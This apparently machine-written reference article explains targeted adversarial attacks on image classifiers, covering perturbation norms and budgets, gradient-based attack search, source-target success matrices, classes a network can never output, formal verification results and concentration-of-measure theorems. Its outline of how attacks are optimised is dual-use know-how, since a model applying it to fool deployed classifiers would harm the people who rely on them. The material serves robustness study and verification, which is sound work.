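# Which target classes adversarial attacks on image classifiers can reach, and how success varies between them

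## Targeted attacks and what "reachable" means

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an adversarial attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the attacker wants a photograph of a lorry to be labelled "ostrich", the label "bus" counts as a failure.

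Targeted attacks date back to the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It posed the problem as a search for the closest image that the classifier would give a label chosen by the attacker. It included a set of slightly altered photographs, all of which AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". Whether an attacker can get any label from any image depends a good deal on what "can" means, and it helps to set the problem up as geometry first.

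### Images as points, labels as regions

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, is therefore a point in 784 dimensions. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers that sort images into the thousand ImageNet classes, has 150,528. By convention each number is between 0 and 1, so all valid images lie in a cube with sides of length 1, written [0,1]ⁿ.

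The network computes a score, called the logit, for each class and assigns the input to the class with the highest logit. (A final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities but keeps their order.) Except for ties, every point of the cube gets exactly one label, so the labels divide the cube into decision regions, one per class. The region of class *j* is the set of inputs that the classifier labels *j*.

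The images in a class's region need not look like that class. Most points of the cube look like static to a person, and the classifier labels those too. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe an experiment in which a network classified a noise-filled image as a television with high confidence. A region also need not be compact. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports evidence that regions are connected, meaning that a path can join any two points with the same label without leaving the region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) argues that any loop inside a region can also be shrunk to a point without leaving it. A connected region can still be very close to one photograph and far from another.

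A targeted attack starts from an image *x* in the region of its source class and looks for a change δ that carries it into the region of the target class *t*:

minimise the size of δ, subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t* and *x* + δ in [0,1]ⁿ,

where *f* is the classifier. Papernot and colleagues kept this apart from a looser goal, in which the attacker may build the input from nothing, for instance a set of speckles that comes out as a 7. They called the version with a given starting image "source/target misclassification". Later work mostly just says "targeted".

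*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one that accepts any wrong label as its target. If *d*(*x*, *j*) is the distance from the image *x* to the region of class *j*, the smallest perturbation that achieves an untargeted attack has size equal to the minimum of *d*(*x*, *j*) over all wrong classes. A targeted attack therefore needs a perturbation at least this large, and exactly this large if its target is the nearest wrong class. The extra perturbation needed to reach the other wrong classes can differ from class to class.

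### Norms and budgets

"Size" needs a definition, and the literature uses several. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three common ones. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change at all. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Many papers also report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 distance divided by *n*. Here are two changes to an MNIST digit:

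| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0013 |

The single white pixel is the smaller change by three of the measures, but ten times the larger by L∞. L2 distance also depends on image size. Shifting every number by 0.1 in a 224 by 224 colour photograph still gives an MSE of 0.01, but the L2 distance rises from 2.8 to about 38.8. An L2 limit of 3 is therefore generous on MNIST and very tight on a photograph. Carlini and Wagner add that no such norm perfectly measures what people see.

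The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. The points within the budget form a ball around the image (under L∞, a small cube). A target class is reachable within the budget when at least one valid image in that ball lies in the target's decision region. Calling a class reachable means little without stating the norm and ε. With an unlimited budget, every class that the classifier assigns to at least one valid image is reachable from every other image, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a lorry with one of an ostrich.

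Success rates therefore change with the perturbation budget ε, sometimes steeply. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another, and they prefer curves that show success across a range of budgets. A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within one budget, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works and records its distance for each image, so one run over a set of images gives the whole curve (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024, *HO-FMN*).

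### How an attack searches

Trying random points is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST digits until a small network misclassified every one, with an average distortion (the square root of the MSE) of 0.058. Random noise about five times as strong, with a standard deviation of 0.3, caused errors on only 5% of the digits. The misclassified regions were close to the original digits, but in directions that random sampling rarely picks.

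Full-access attacks use the network's own gradients. Training computes how the error would respond to a small change in each internal weight, then adjusts the weights. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels, keeping the weights fixed. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to giving the target label. A common choice is the gap between the highest other logit and the target's logit. The gradient shows which way to change each of the *n* input numbers to lower the loss. The attack takes a small step in that direction, clips any number outside the range from 0 to 1, and, if there is a fixed budget, pulls the image back inside the ball. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process until the network gives the target label or the steps run out.

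To keep the change small without restricting it to a fixed ball, Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖ + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ), where *g* is the logit gap, set to zero once the target has the highest logit. The constant *c* weights the second term against the first. If *c* is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, but if it is too large, the early steps take the quickest route to the target label and ignore the distance, so the attack makes a needlessly large change. They therefore search for the smallest *c* that still produces the target label. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar weighted sum with an older optimisation routine.

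None of this guarantees the best solution, because the loss is not convex. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss, even when the target region is a short distance away in another direction. Carlini and Wagner partly address this by restarting from several random points near the original image.

### Existence, reach and search

When someone reports that an attack failed to produce the label "ostrich", three different things may have happened, and reports often run them together.

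The network may have no ostrich region. A class has a region if its logit is the highest somewhere in the cube, and a classifier need not have a region for every label. For most classes, we can confirm that a region exists without an attack, because any test photograph that the classifier gives that label is a point in the region. Only labels that the classifier never assigns in testing remain in doubt. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites a theorem that, under certain conditions on the architecture, decision regions are either empty or unbounded. Even an unbounded region need not help an attacker, because it may lie entirely outside the cube of valid images.

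A target class can also be unreachable because its region, though it exists, lies outside the perturbation budget around the image. Whether the region exists depends only on the network, but whether an attack can reach it also depends on the image, the norm and ε. The same class can be reachable from one photograph of a lorry but not from another.

A targeted attack can also fail because it missed the target class's region, even though that region comes within the perturbation budget. Every part of the search affects whether this happens, including the loss, the step size, the number of steps, the restarts and even the software.

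A successful attack shows that the target region exists and lies within the budget, because the altered image is itself a point in that region. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the image. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. It does not establish whether the region exists or whether it lies within the budget. Mura and colleagues compare this to hunting for bugs in software, where finding none does not prove that there are none. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, concludes that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search procedure used.

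*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some combinations of loss and model give the attacker useless gradients, so the search fails even when adversarial examples exist within the allowed set. Carlini and Wagner attacked one MNIST network using the hardest target for each image, and their success rate ranged from 17% to 100% when they varied only the loss function. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of the same untargeted attack, APGD, on CIFAR-10. They scored each attack by how close its curve of success against budget came to the best curve that any of their attacks had achieved. One software library's version scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%, so someone who used only the weaker version would have thought the networks were much more robust than they were.

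### The source-target matrix

Most experiments attack many images and report a success rate, which depends on the images and targets included. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), a study of how image size affects attacks, defines success at three levels. Success for one pair, source *i* and target *j*, is the probability that an image drawn from class *i* has a point labelled *j* within the budget. Success for one target is the average of those probabilities over all other classes as sources. Success for the whole classifier is the average over every ordered pair of different classes. With *m* classes there are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, which is 90 for the ten digits and 999,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

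These definitions concern which targets can be reached, but an experiment can count only the successes its attack found, so a measured rate is a lower bound on the true one. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the target success rate, they exclude images that belong to the target class and images that the classifier already labels as the target. Without the second exclusion, some of the classifier's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks with a perturbation of size zero.

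The pairs can be arranged in a source-target matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The invented example below is for a classifier with three classes and equally many images of each. The cells give success rates at a fixed budget.

| Source | Target: cat | Target: dog | Target: ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 100% | 10% |
| Dog | 100% | – | 20% |
| Ship | 95% | 95% | – |

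The average success rate over the six cells is 70%, but the column averages are 97.5% for cat, 97.5% for dog and 15% for ship. An attacker can almost always get the label cat or dog, but rarely ship. The row averages are lower for cat pictures (55%) and dog pictures (60%) than for ship pictures (95%) only because the cat and dog rows include attacks that target ship, not because those pictures are harder to attack.

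An unreachable class is harder to notice in the average success rate when there are more classes. If attacks never reach one class but always reach every other, the average is 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand.

Carlini and Wagner deal with this by choosing targets in three ways. In the average case, they draw the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best case for the attacker, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest, which amounts to an untargeted attack. In the worst case, they do the same but report the hardest. In the invented matrix, the best case succeeds on at least 98% of images. The worst case succeeds on 40 to 42%, depending on how much the failures among the ship pictures overlap.

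That worst-case figure is still well above the 15% in the ship column because ship pictures, which cannot have "ship" as a target, raise it. "Worst case" has two meanings in the literature. Carlini and Wagner use the hardest target for each image, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the one target class that is hardest over the whole dataset. The per-image version is the stricter test when the hardest target varies between images, but it doesn't identify a single hardest class.

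Distortion figures need the same care as success rates. When an attack sometimes fails, researchers often average the distortion (the size of the change to the image) over the successes only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, a loss that succeeded on 18% of the hardest targets had less than half the mean distortion of one that succeeded on all of them, because its average excluded the difficult cases.

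Testing every target class takes a lot of compute when there are many classes, so on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner drew 100 random target classes and took the easiest and hardest of those. If one of the 999 wrong classes were unreachable for some image, a random sample of 100 would include it about one time in ten.

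## Proving that a network can or cannot output a class

One valid image that a classifier labels "ostrich" proves that the classifier can output that class and that, with an unlimited perturbation budget, every other image can be changed into one labeled "ostrich". Logits change continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" has strictly the highest logit at that image, it still has the highest logit after any small enough change. The set of images labeled "ostrich" therefore has nonzero volume.

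The same image limits how far away the region can be. If *x* is a photograph of a lorry and *y* is the image labelled "ostrich", then adding δ = *y* − *x* to *x* changes the label to "ostrich", so the ostrich region is no further from *x* than *y* is. Two valid images differ by at most 1 under L∞ and by at most √*n* under L2, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. These distances are far too large to serve as budgets, but they show that a large enough budget exists for any label the classifier has given to a valid image.

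The usual ImageNet test set has 50 photographs of each class, 50,000 in total. The existence of a label's region stays in doubt only if the classifier gives that label to none of the 50,000, correctly or by mistake.

### Classes that can never come first

For a label that no test image receives, we can sometimes prove from the network's weights alone that no image ever will. The last layer of most classifiers is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of *d* numbers called features, written *h*, and the last layer computes the logit of class *i* as

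*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ.

The weight vector *w*ᵢ holds one weight per feature, and the bias *b*ᵢ is a constant. The network outputs class *j* if class *j*'s logit is higher than all the others.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) studied this problem in language models, which choose the next word from a vocabulary much as an image classifier chooses a label. It proved a theorem about the convex hull of the words' weight vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. If a word's weight vector lies inside the hull and the layer has no biases, then for every input some word on the edge of the hull gets at least as high a probability.

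With biases, and with no restriction on *h*, class *j* can win outright for some *h* unless there are non-negative numbers λᵢ, one for each other class and adding up to 1, such that

Σ λᵢ*w*ᵢ = *w*ⱼ and Σ λᵢ*b*ᵢ ≥ *b*ⱼ.

In words, a weighted average of the other weight vectors equals *j*'s own, and the same average of their biases is at least *j*'s bias. If such numbers exist, the weighted average of the other logits is *w*ⱼ · *h* + Σ λᵢ*b*ᵢ, which is at least *z*ⱼ for every *h*. An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, so at least one other class ties with *j* or beats it. Conversely, *j* can win if no such numbers exist, which follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result on when a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

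If a classifier has three classes, a single feature *h*, weights of −1, 0 and 1, and zero biases, its logits are −*h*, 0 and *h*. Either the first or third logit is always at least 0, so the middle class can tie at *h* = 0 but never wins outright. Its weight and bias are the averages of the other two classes' weights and biases. If we raise its bias to 0.5, the average of the other biases is too low to meet the condition, and the middle class wins whenever *h* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

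| Middle bias and allowed features | Weight −1 wins | Weight 0 wins | Weight 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, any *h* | *h* < 0 | never | *h* > 0 |
| 0.5, any *h* | *h* < −0.5 | −0.5 < *h* < 0.5 | *h* > 0.5 |
| 0.5, *h* ≥ 0 | never | *h* < 0.5 | *h* > 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0 ≤ *h* ≤ 0.3 | never | always | never |

The last two rows are closer to real image classifiers. Many of these pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the last layer receives only non-negative features. This makes it easier for there to be a class that can never be output, because the average of the other weight vectors only has to be at least as large as *w*ⱼ in every coordinate, rather than equal to it. In the third row, the class with weight −1 can never win because the middle class has both a larger weight and a larger bias.

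Pixel values also have limits, so the features do too. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, point out that these limits matter once the layer has biases. Without biases, multiplying *h* by a positive number leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so a class that wins for some feature vector also wins for one close to zero. With biases, a class may win only for features larger than the network can produce, as with the class with weight 1 in the last row. If each feature has a lower and an upper limit, class *j* can never win outright if and only if some fixed weighted average of the other logits is at least *z*ⱼ for every feature vector within the limits.

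Even these limits usually allow feature vectors that no image produces. The test on the last layer can therefore prove that a label is impossible, but if it finds a feature vector for which the label wins, there may still be no image that produces that vector. For a classifier with no hidden layers, the test with limits of 0 and 1 is exact because the features are the pixels themselves.

### How often such classes occur

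Grivas and colleagues looked for impossible outputs in 150 public language and translation models. These models are more likely to have them than image classifiers, because each output is one of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) but is computed from only a few hundred features.

The search first tried a fast method, which started from a feature vector equal to the token's weight vector. If another token had the highest logit, the method reflected the feature vector across the boundary where the two tokens' logits were equal, and it repeated this up to 2,500 times. If that failed, a slower linear programme either found a feature vector that gave the token the highest logit or proved that none existed with every feature between −100 and 100.

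None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an impossible token. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one group of 32 models released by researchers in Helsinki. Each affected model had between 1 and 184 impossible tokens. Grivas and colleagues counted 427 distinct ones. Only two were word stems, and most of the rest were single characters or garbled strings. They concluded that the effect on translations would be negligible. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that their code found no impossible tokens in two more language models.

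The two-stage search also shows that failing to find a winning feature vector for a token does not prove that none exists. In one English–German model, the fast stage failed on 184 tokens, but the linear programme then found a winning feature vector for each. In three Chinese–English models that differed only in their random starting weights, the fast stage left 8, 3 and 366 tokens for the second stage, and again all of the tokens were possible.

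Most image classifiers have far more features per class. With *m* classes and at least *m* − 1 features, weight vectors in general position (roughly, with no special alignment) are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. No corner is an average of the others, so every class can get the highest score. Every ranking of the classes is also possible, whereas four classes with only two features allow 12 of the 24 rankings without biases and 18 with them.

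ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, which is enough for the simplex argument to apply. The smaller ResNet-18 has 512, which is too few, but impossible classes are still unlikely. When Grivas and colleagues drew random weights for 10,000 classes, they expected no impossible classes with more than about 30 features. The simplex argument also assumes that features can take any value. A ReLU restricts them to non-negative values, which can make a class impossible even when the network has enough features. A test image that the network assigns to a class is therefore better proof that it can output that class.

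### Proving a target out of reach within a budget

A class that the network can output may still be out of reach from a particular image within a particular budget. A failed attack is weak evidence of this. Formal verification can prove it, and no other method in this reference can. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For a target class *t* and the ball of images within the budget, the question is whether the ball contains an image *x*′ with

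*z*ₜ(*x*′) ≥ *z*ᵢ(*x*′) for every other class *i*.

The verifier may prove that no such image exists, produce one as a counterexample, or run out of time. A proof covers every point in the ball, including points no attack has tried.

Verifiers can check infinitely many points because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. A common method first computes, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on every value the network computes. If the upper limit on *z*ₜ − *z*ᵢ is below zero for some class *i*, the network cannot output *t* for any of these points. Otherwise, the verifier uses branch and bound, which picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and computes tighter limits for each case.

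For a small example, suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and *z*ₜ − *z*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − 1.5. Each ReLU can be as large as 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper limit of 0.5, which is positive and therefore doesn't rule out *t*. Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 gives a tighter limit. On each side, one of the ReLUs is zero, so the upper limit falls to −0.5. This proves that *z*ₜ is below *z*ᵢ for every *x* in the range, so the network never outputs *t* there.

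Each split on an undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, and larger perturbation budgets leave more ReLUs undecided. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so every known method takes very long in the worst case.

### Targeted robustness in DeepSafe

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "targeted robustness" for a guarantee that a network never assigns a particular label to any input in a given region. The paper's example is a car that reads traffic lights. Its designers may accept that it sometimes mistakes green for yellow, but want a proof that it never mistakes green for red.

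They checked regions around groups of known inputs. A clustering program divided the labelled data into groups and kept splitting any group with mixed labels until each had only one. For a group with label *l*, centre *c* and average distance *r* from the centre, they asked a verifier called Reluplex whether some input *x* satisfied

‖*x* − *c*‖₁ ≤ *r* and *z*ₜ(*x*) ≥ *z*ₗ(*x*),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). If no such input exists, *t* never catches up with *l* and the network cannot output it in that region. If one does exist, the network may still not output *t* there. Suppose *l* is cat, *t* is ship, and the logits at some point are 2 for cat, 2.5 for ship and 3 for dog. Reluplex would return this point as a counterexample for ship, although the network labels it "dog". A proof of targeted robustness is therefore conclusive, but a counterexample proves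 only that the network can make some error in the region.

Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network they checked takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest groups, with a limit of 12 hours for each, and published counts for 36 of them. Reluplex ruled out every wrong action in 18 groups and some wrong actions in 9 more. It found counterexamples in 6 and timed out without any result in 3. The proofs cover less space than the clustering suggests, because the clustering used L2 distance and Reluplex could handle only L1. In five dimensions, an L1 ball fills about 5% of the L2 ball with the same radius.

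On MNIST, the paper checked the ten densest groups against each of the nine wrong digits. Reluplex found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 combinations. The two exceptions were in the two densest groups, and in both the target digit had the lowest logit at the group's centre. The paper does not say whether Reluplex proved these two targets unreachable or timed out. Each of the 88 counterexamples shows only that the target's logit equalled or exceeded the correct digit's, which does not prove that the network can output the target.

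### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifiers now cope with much larger networks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on common hardware. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors. These are its results on some of the image classifiers:

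| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has the best result, but size is only one source of difficulty. There are only 18 VGG16 questions, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. The other three benchmarks exclude questions that a simple method could answer. Vision transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the two tested here are far smaller than those in ordinary use. The budget for both was 1/255 under L∞, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

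Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. The organisers reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. The competition therefore cannot show whether ACT's 77 extra proofs are sound. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN received one such mark. Rounding further complicates the proofs, because many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic.

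Results on whole test sets give a better idea of which budgets are practical. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained to make proofs possible, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of the test images that no change within 2/255 altered the label. It timed out on 6.6%. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN found proofs for only 60.3% of images and timed out on 14.3%. When the narrower architecture was trained for a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was only 57.2%, and 35.5% of images had proofs. On TinyImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, accuracy was 41.2% and 27.8% of images had proofs.

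These proofs rule out all wrong labels at once, so for about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images, none of the nine targets is reachable within 2/255 on the first of those networks. In the competition, verifiers check whether a network can output *any* wrong class. A counterexample therefore identifies one reachable label but doesn't show whether the others are reachable. To find out, a researcher would have to run the verifier separately for each remaining label, up to eight times for a CIFAR-10 image and 998 times for an ImageNet photograph.

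## Theorems on how close a chosen class lies to a typical image

Some proofs apply to every classifier, whereas a verifier handles one network, one image and one perturbation budget at a time. These proofs show that any decision region with enough volume (the share of the cube [0,1]ⁿ that it fills) lies close to almost every point of the cube.

### Concentration of measure

Images whose average brightness is at most 0.5 fill half the cube. If we draw an image at random, choosing each of its *n* numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its average brightness will be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12*n*). If the image is too bright by *e*, we can bring it into the darker half by lowering every number by *e*, which moves it an L2 distance of *e*√*n*. The √*n* cancels, so this distance is typically about 1/√12, or 0.29, however many dimensions there are. About 99.97%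 of the cube lies within a distance of 1 of the darker half. For comparison, two images drawn this way are about 23 apart at the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 158 apart at 224 by 224 pixels.

This effect is called concentration of measure, and it does not depend on the shape of the set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that if a set has volume *V*, the points within L2 distance ε of it fill at least

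Φ(Φ⁻¹(*V*) + √(2π) ε)

of the cube, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For a set that fills half the cube, Φ⁻¹(*V*) is zero. At least 99.4% of the cube then lies within a distance of 1, and all but about three points in ten million lie within a distance of 2. The formula doesn't contain *n*. Similar results hold on spheres and balls, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises.

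### The untargeted theorem

Every class except possibly one has a decision region that fills at most half the cube. For such a class *c*, the other labels together fill at least half, so almost every point lies close to a point with a label other than *c*. The points that the classifier labels *c* and that have no other label within distance ε fill at most a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.

That is a statement about volume, and most of the volume of the cube is static. To say something about images, Shafahi and colleagues assume that the images of class *c* have a probability density with a finite maximum, *U*. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, *U* would be 1, and it rises as they bunch together. The probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most *U* times the volume of the safe points. So with probability at least

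1 − *U* e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

either the classifier mislabels the image to begin with or some image within L2 distance ε has a different label. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it to π, which is what the proof supports.)

A moderately large *U* weakens the bound only slightly. With *U* = 1,000 and ε = 2, the probability is still at least 99.97%. The choice of norm matters more. The formula is the same under L∞, but budgets are far smaller, and at 8/255 the lower bound on the probability is −4, which is uninformative.

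### From any wrong label to a chosen one

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Shamir, Safran and colleagues objected that arguments of this kind work only for untargeted attacks, because an image near the edge of its region probably has just one other region across the boundary. That intuition comes from two or three dimensions, but in a high-dimensional cube, a thousand regions can all be close to the same point if each has enough volume.

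Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned this into a theorem in June 2026. They assume every class's region fills at least a fixed share *V*₀ of the cube. For a target class *j*, they first find a distance ε₀ at which the neighbourhood of *j*'s region fills more than half the cube, then apply the ordinary result to that neighbourhood.

Let ε₀ be slightly more than √(ln(1/*V*₀)/π), and let *B* be the set of points further than ε₀ from *j*'s region. Suppose *B* filled half the cube or more. By concentration of measure, the points within ε₀ of *B* would then fill all but e^(−πε₀²) of the cube, and this remainder is smaller than *V*₀. The region of *j* would be too big to fit into it, so some point of the region would lie within ε₀ of *B*, contradicting the definition of *B*. Therefore *B* fills less than half the cube, and the points within ε₀ of *j*'s region fill more than half.

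A further distance ε beyond this neighbourhood takes in all but e^(−πε²) of the cube. If the source class has maximum density *U*, at least 1 − *U* e^(−πε²) of its images therefore lie within ε + ε₀ of the target region. (The published formula uses 2ε₀, although the proof needs only slightly more than ε₀.)

The untargeted argument needs the distance ε, so the price of choosing the label is ε₀. It depends on the logarithm of *V*₀ and not on *n*. For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, ε₀ is √(6.91/π), or 1.48. The more numbers an image has, the more thinly an attacker can spread this distance. Dividing by √*n* and multiplying by 255 gives the added change as a root mean square, in grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale:

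| Volume of the target region | MNIST digit (*n* = 784) | CIFAR-10 photograph (*n* = 3,072) | 224-pixel photograph (*n* = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19.1 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| e^(−0.01*n*) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Making the region a thousand times smaller adds less than half a grey level at the largest size. So with a fixed *V*₀, the theorem would explain why an attacker could make a classifier give a large photograph any label with a change nobody could see.

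Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also conclude that, as *n* grows, a targeted attack needs hardly any more distortion than an untargeted one. This conclusion depends on their fixing the mean squared error, which makes ε grow in proportion to √*n* while ε₀ stays the same, so the ratio of ε + ε₀ to ε tends to 1. But a fixed mean squared error soon allows far more distortion than the untargeted attack needs. If we instead fix the guaranteed success rate at 99%, with images spread evenly over the cube, the untargeted bound is 1.21 and the targeted bound, for *V*₀ = 1/1,000, is 2.69. The targeted bound is then 2.2 times the untargeted one at every *n*, although distortions of either size become invisible in a large enough image. Both bounds are upper limits on the distance, so we can't use either ratio to predict how much harder targeted attacks are on a real network.

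### Regions that shrink as images grow

In the last row of the table, the volume *V*₀ shrinks with *n* as e^(−0.01*n*). Its logarithm is proportional to *n*, so ε₀ grows in proportion to √*n*. A larger image therefore no longer reduces the added perturbation, which stays at about 14 grey levels.

A shrinkage rate of 0.01 is easy to reach. The share of the cube filled by images in which no pixel value exceeds 0.99 shrinks at about this rate. For a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph, that share is a fraction with more than 650 zeros after the decimal point.

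This region is nevertheless close to every image. In a random image, about 1% of the numbers exceed 0.99, none by more than 0.01, so moving the image into the region takes a root-mean-square change of 0.15 grey levels. The images with average brightness below about 0.46 fill roughly the same share of the cube, but a random image is about 10 grey levels away from them. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to regions this small, though they may still be close to a typical image.

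It is unclear whether real networks have a usable *V*₀. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that *m* regions share the whole cube, so their average volume is 1/*m*, and that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible part. But neither the average nor accuracy guarantees a minimum volume. One region could fill nearly the whole cube without changing the average, and photographs occupy so little of the cube that a network could label every one correctly and still give almost all the remaining points a single label. Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier with an extra "don't know" label for unfamiliar inputs. An attacker could still push images into "don't know", but the region of every ordinary class might be tiny.

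Networks without such a label seem to behave a little like this. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million white-noise images to an MNIST network with 99.2% test accuracy, and it labelled most of them "8". In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird". Retraining from different starting weights or switching to other architectures did not change this.

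Borji and Lin also tried a million noise images on networks trained on ImageNet. One ResNet never output 539 of the thousand classes, and another never output 564. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each gave all the images a single label. These counts do not measure the volume each class occupies in image space, because the noise contained faint structure taken from CIFAR-10 photographs and the images were 32 pixels wide instead of the usual 224.

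Even perfectly uniform noise would not be enough to measure a very small region. A region that a million random points all miss might fill a ten-millionth of the cube, or only the e^(−0.01*n*) volume in the table. For a 224-pixel photograph, the distance added by the theorem would be 1.5 grey levels in the first case and 14 in the second.

### How tightly real images cluster

The theorem's other assumption, that the density *U* stays bounded, holds up less well. If each number in a class's images varied over only half of the range from 0 to 1, the images would fit into a box of volume 2⁻ⁿ. The density would then have to reach at least 2ⁿ somewhere, a factor too large for any budget of ordinary size to offset.

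Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on their own datasets. They fitted a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most, second most and so on. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/*n*,

so that the volume is e^(−λ*n*) and a typical side has length e^(−λ). They call a class localised when most of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially in this way. A larger λ means a tighter cluster.

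A box fitted around a set of images has zero volume if there are fewer images than dimensions. The researchers' VegSeed dataset has 300 photographs of vegetable seeds in each of its 15 classes, while a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 dimensions. They therefore kept to low resolutions and made at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Food-30 contains photographs of 30 kinds of dish. ResynthDB contains images from ten AI generators, and the classifier has to identify which generator made each image.

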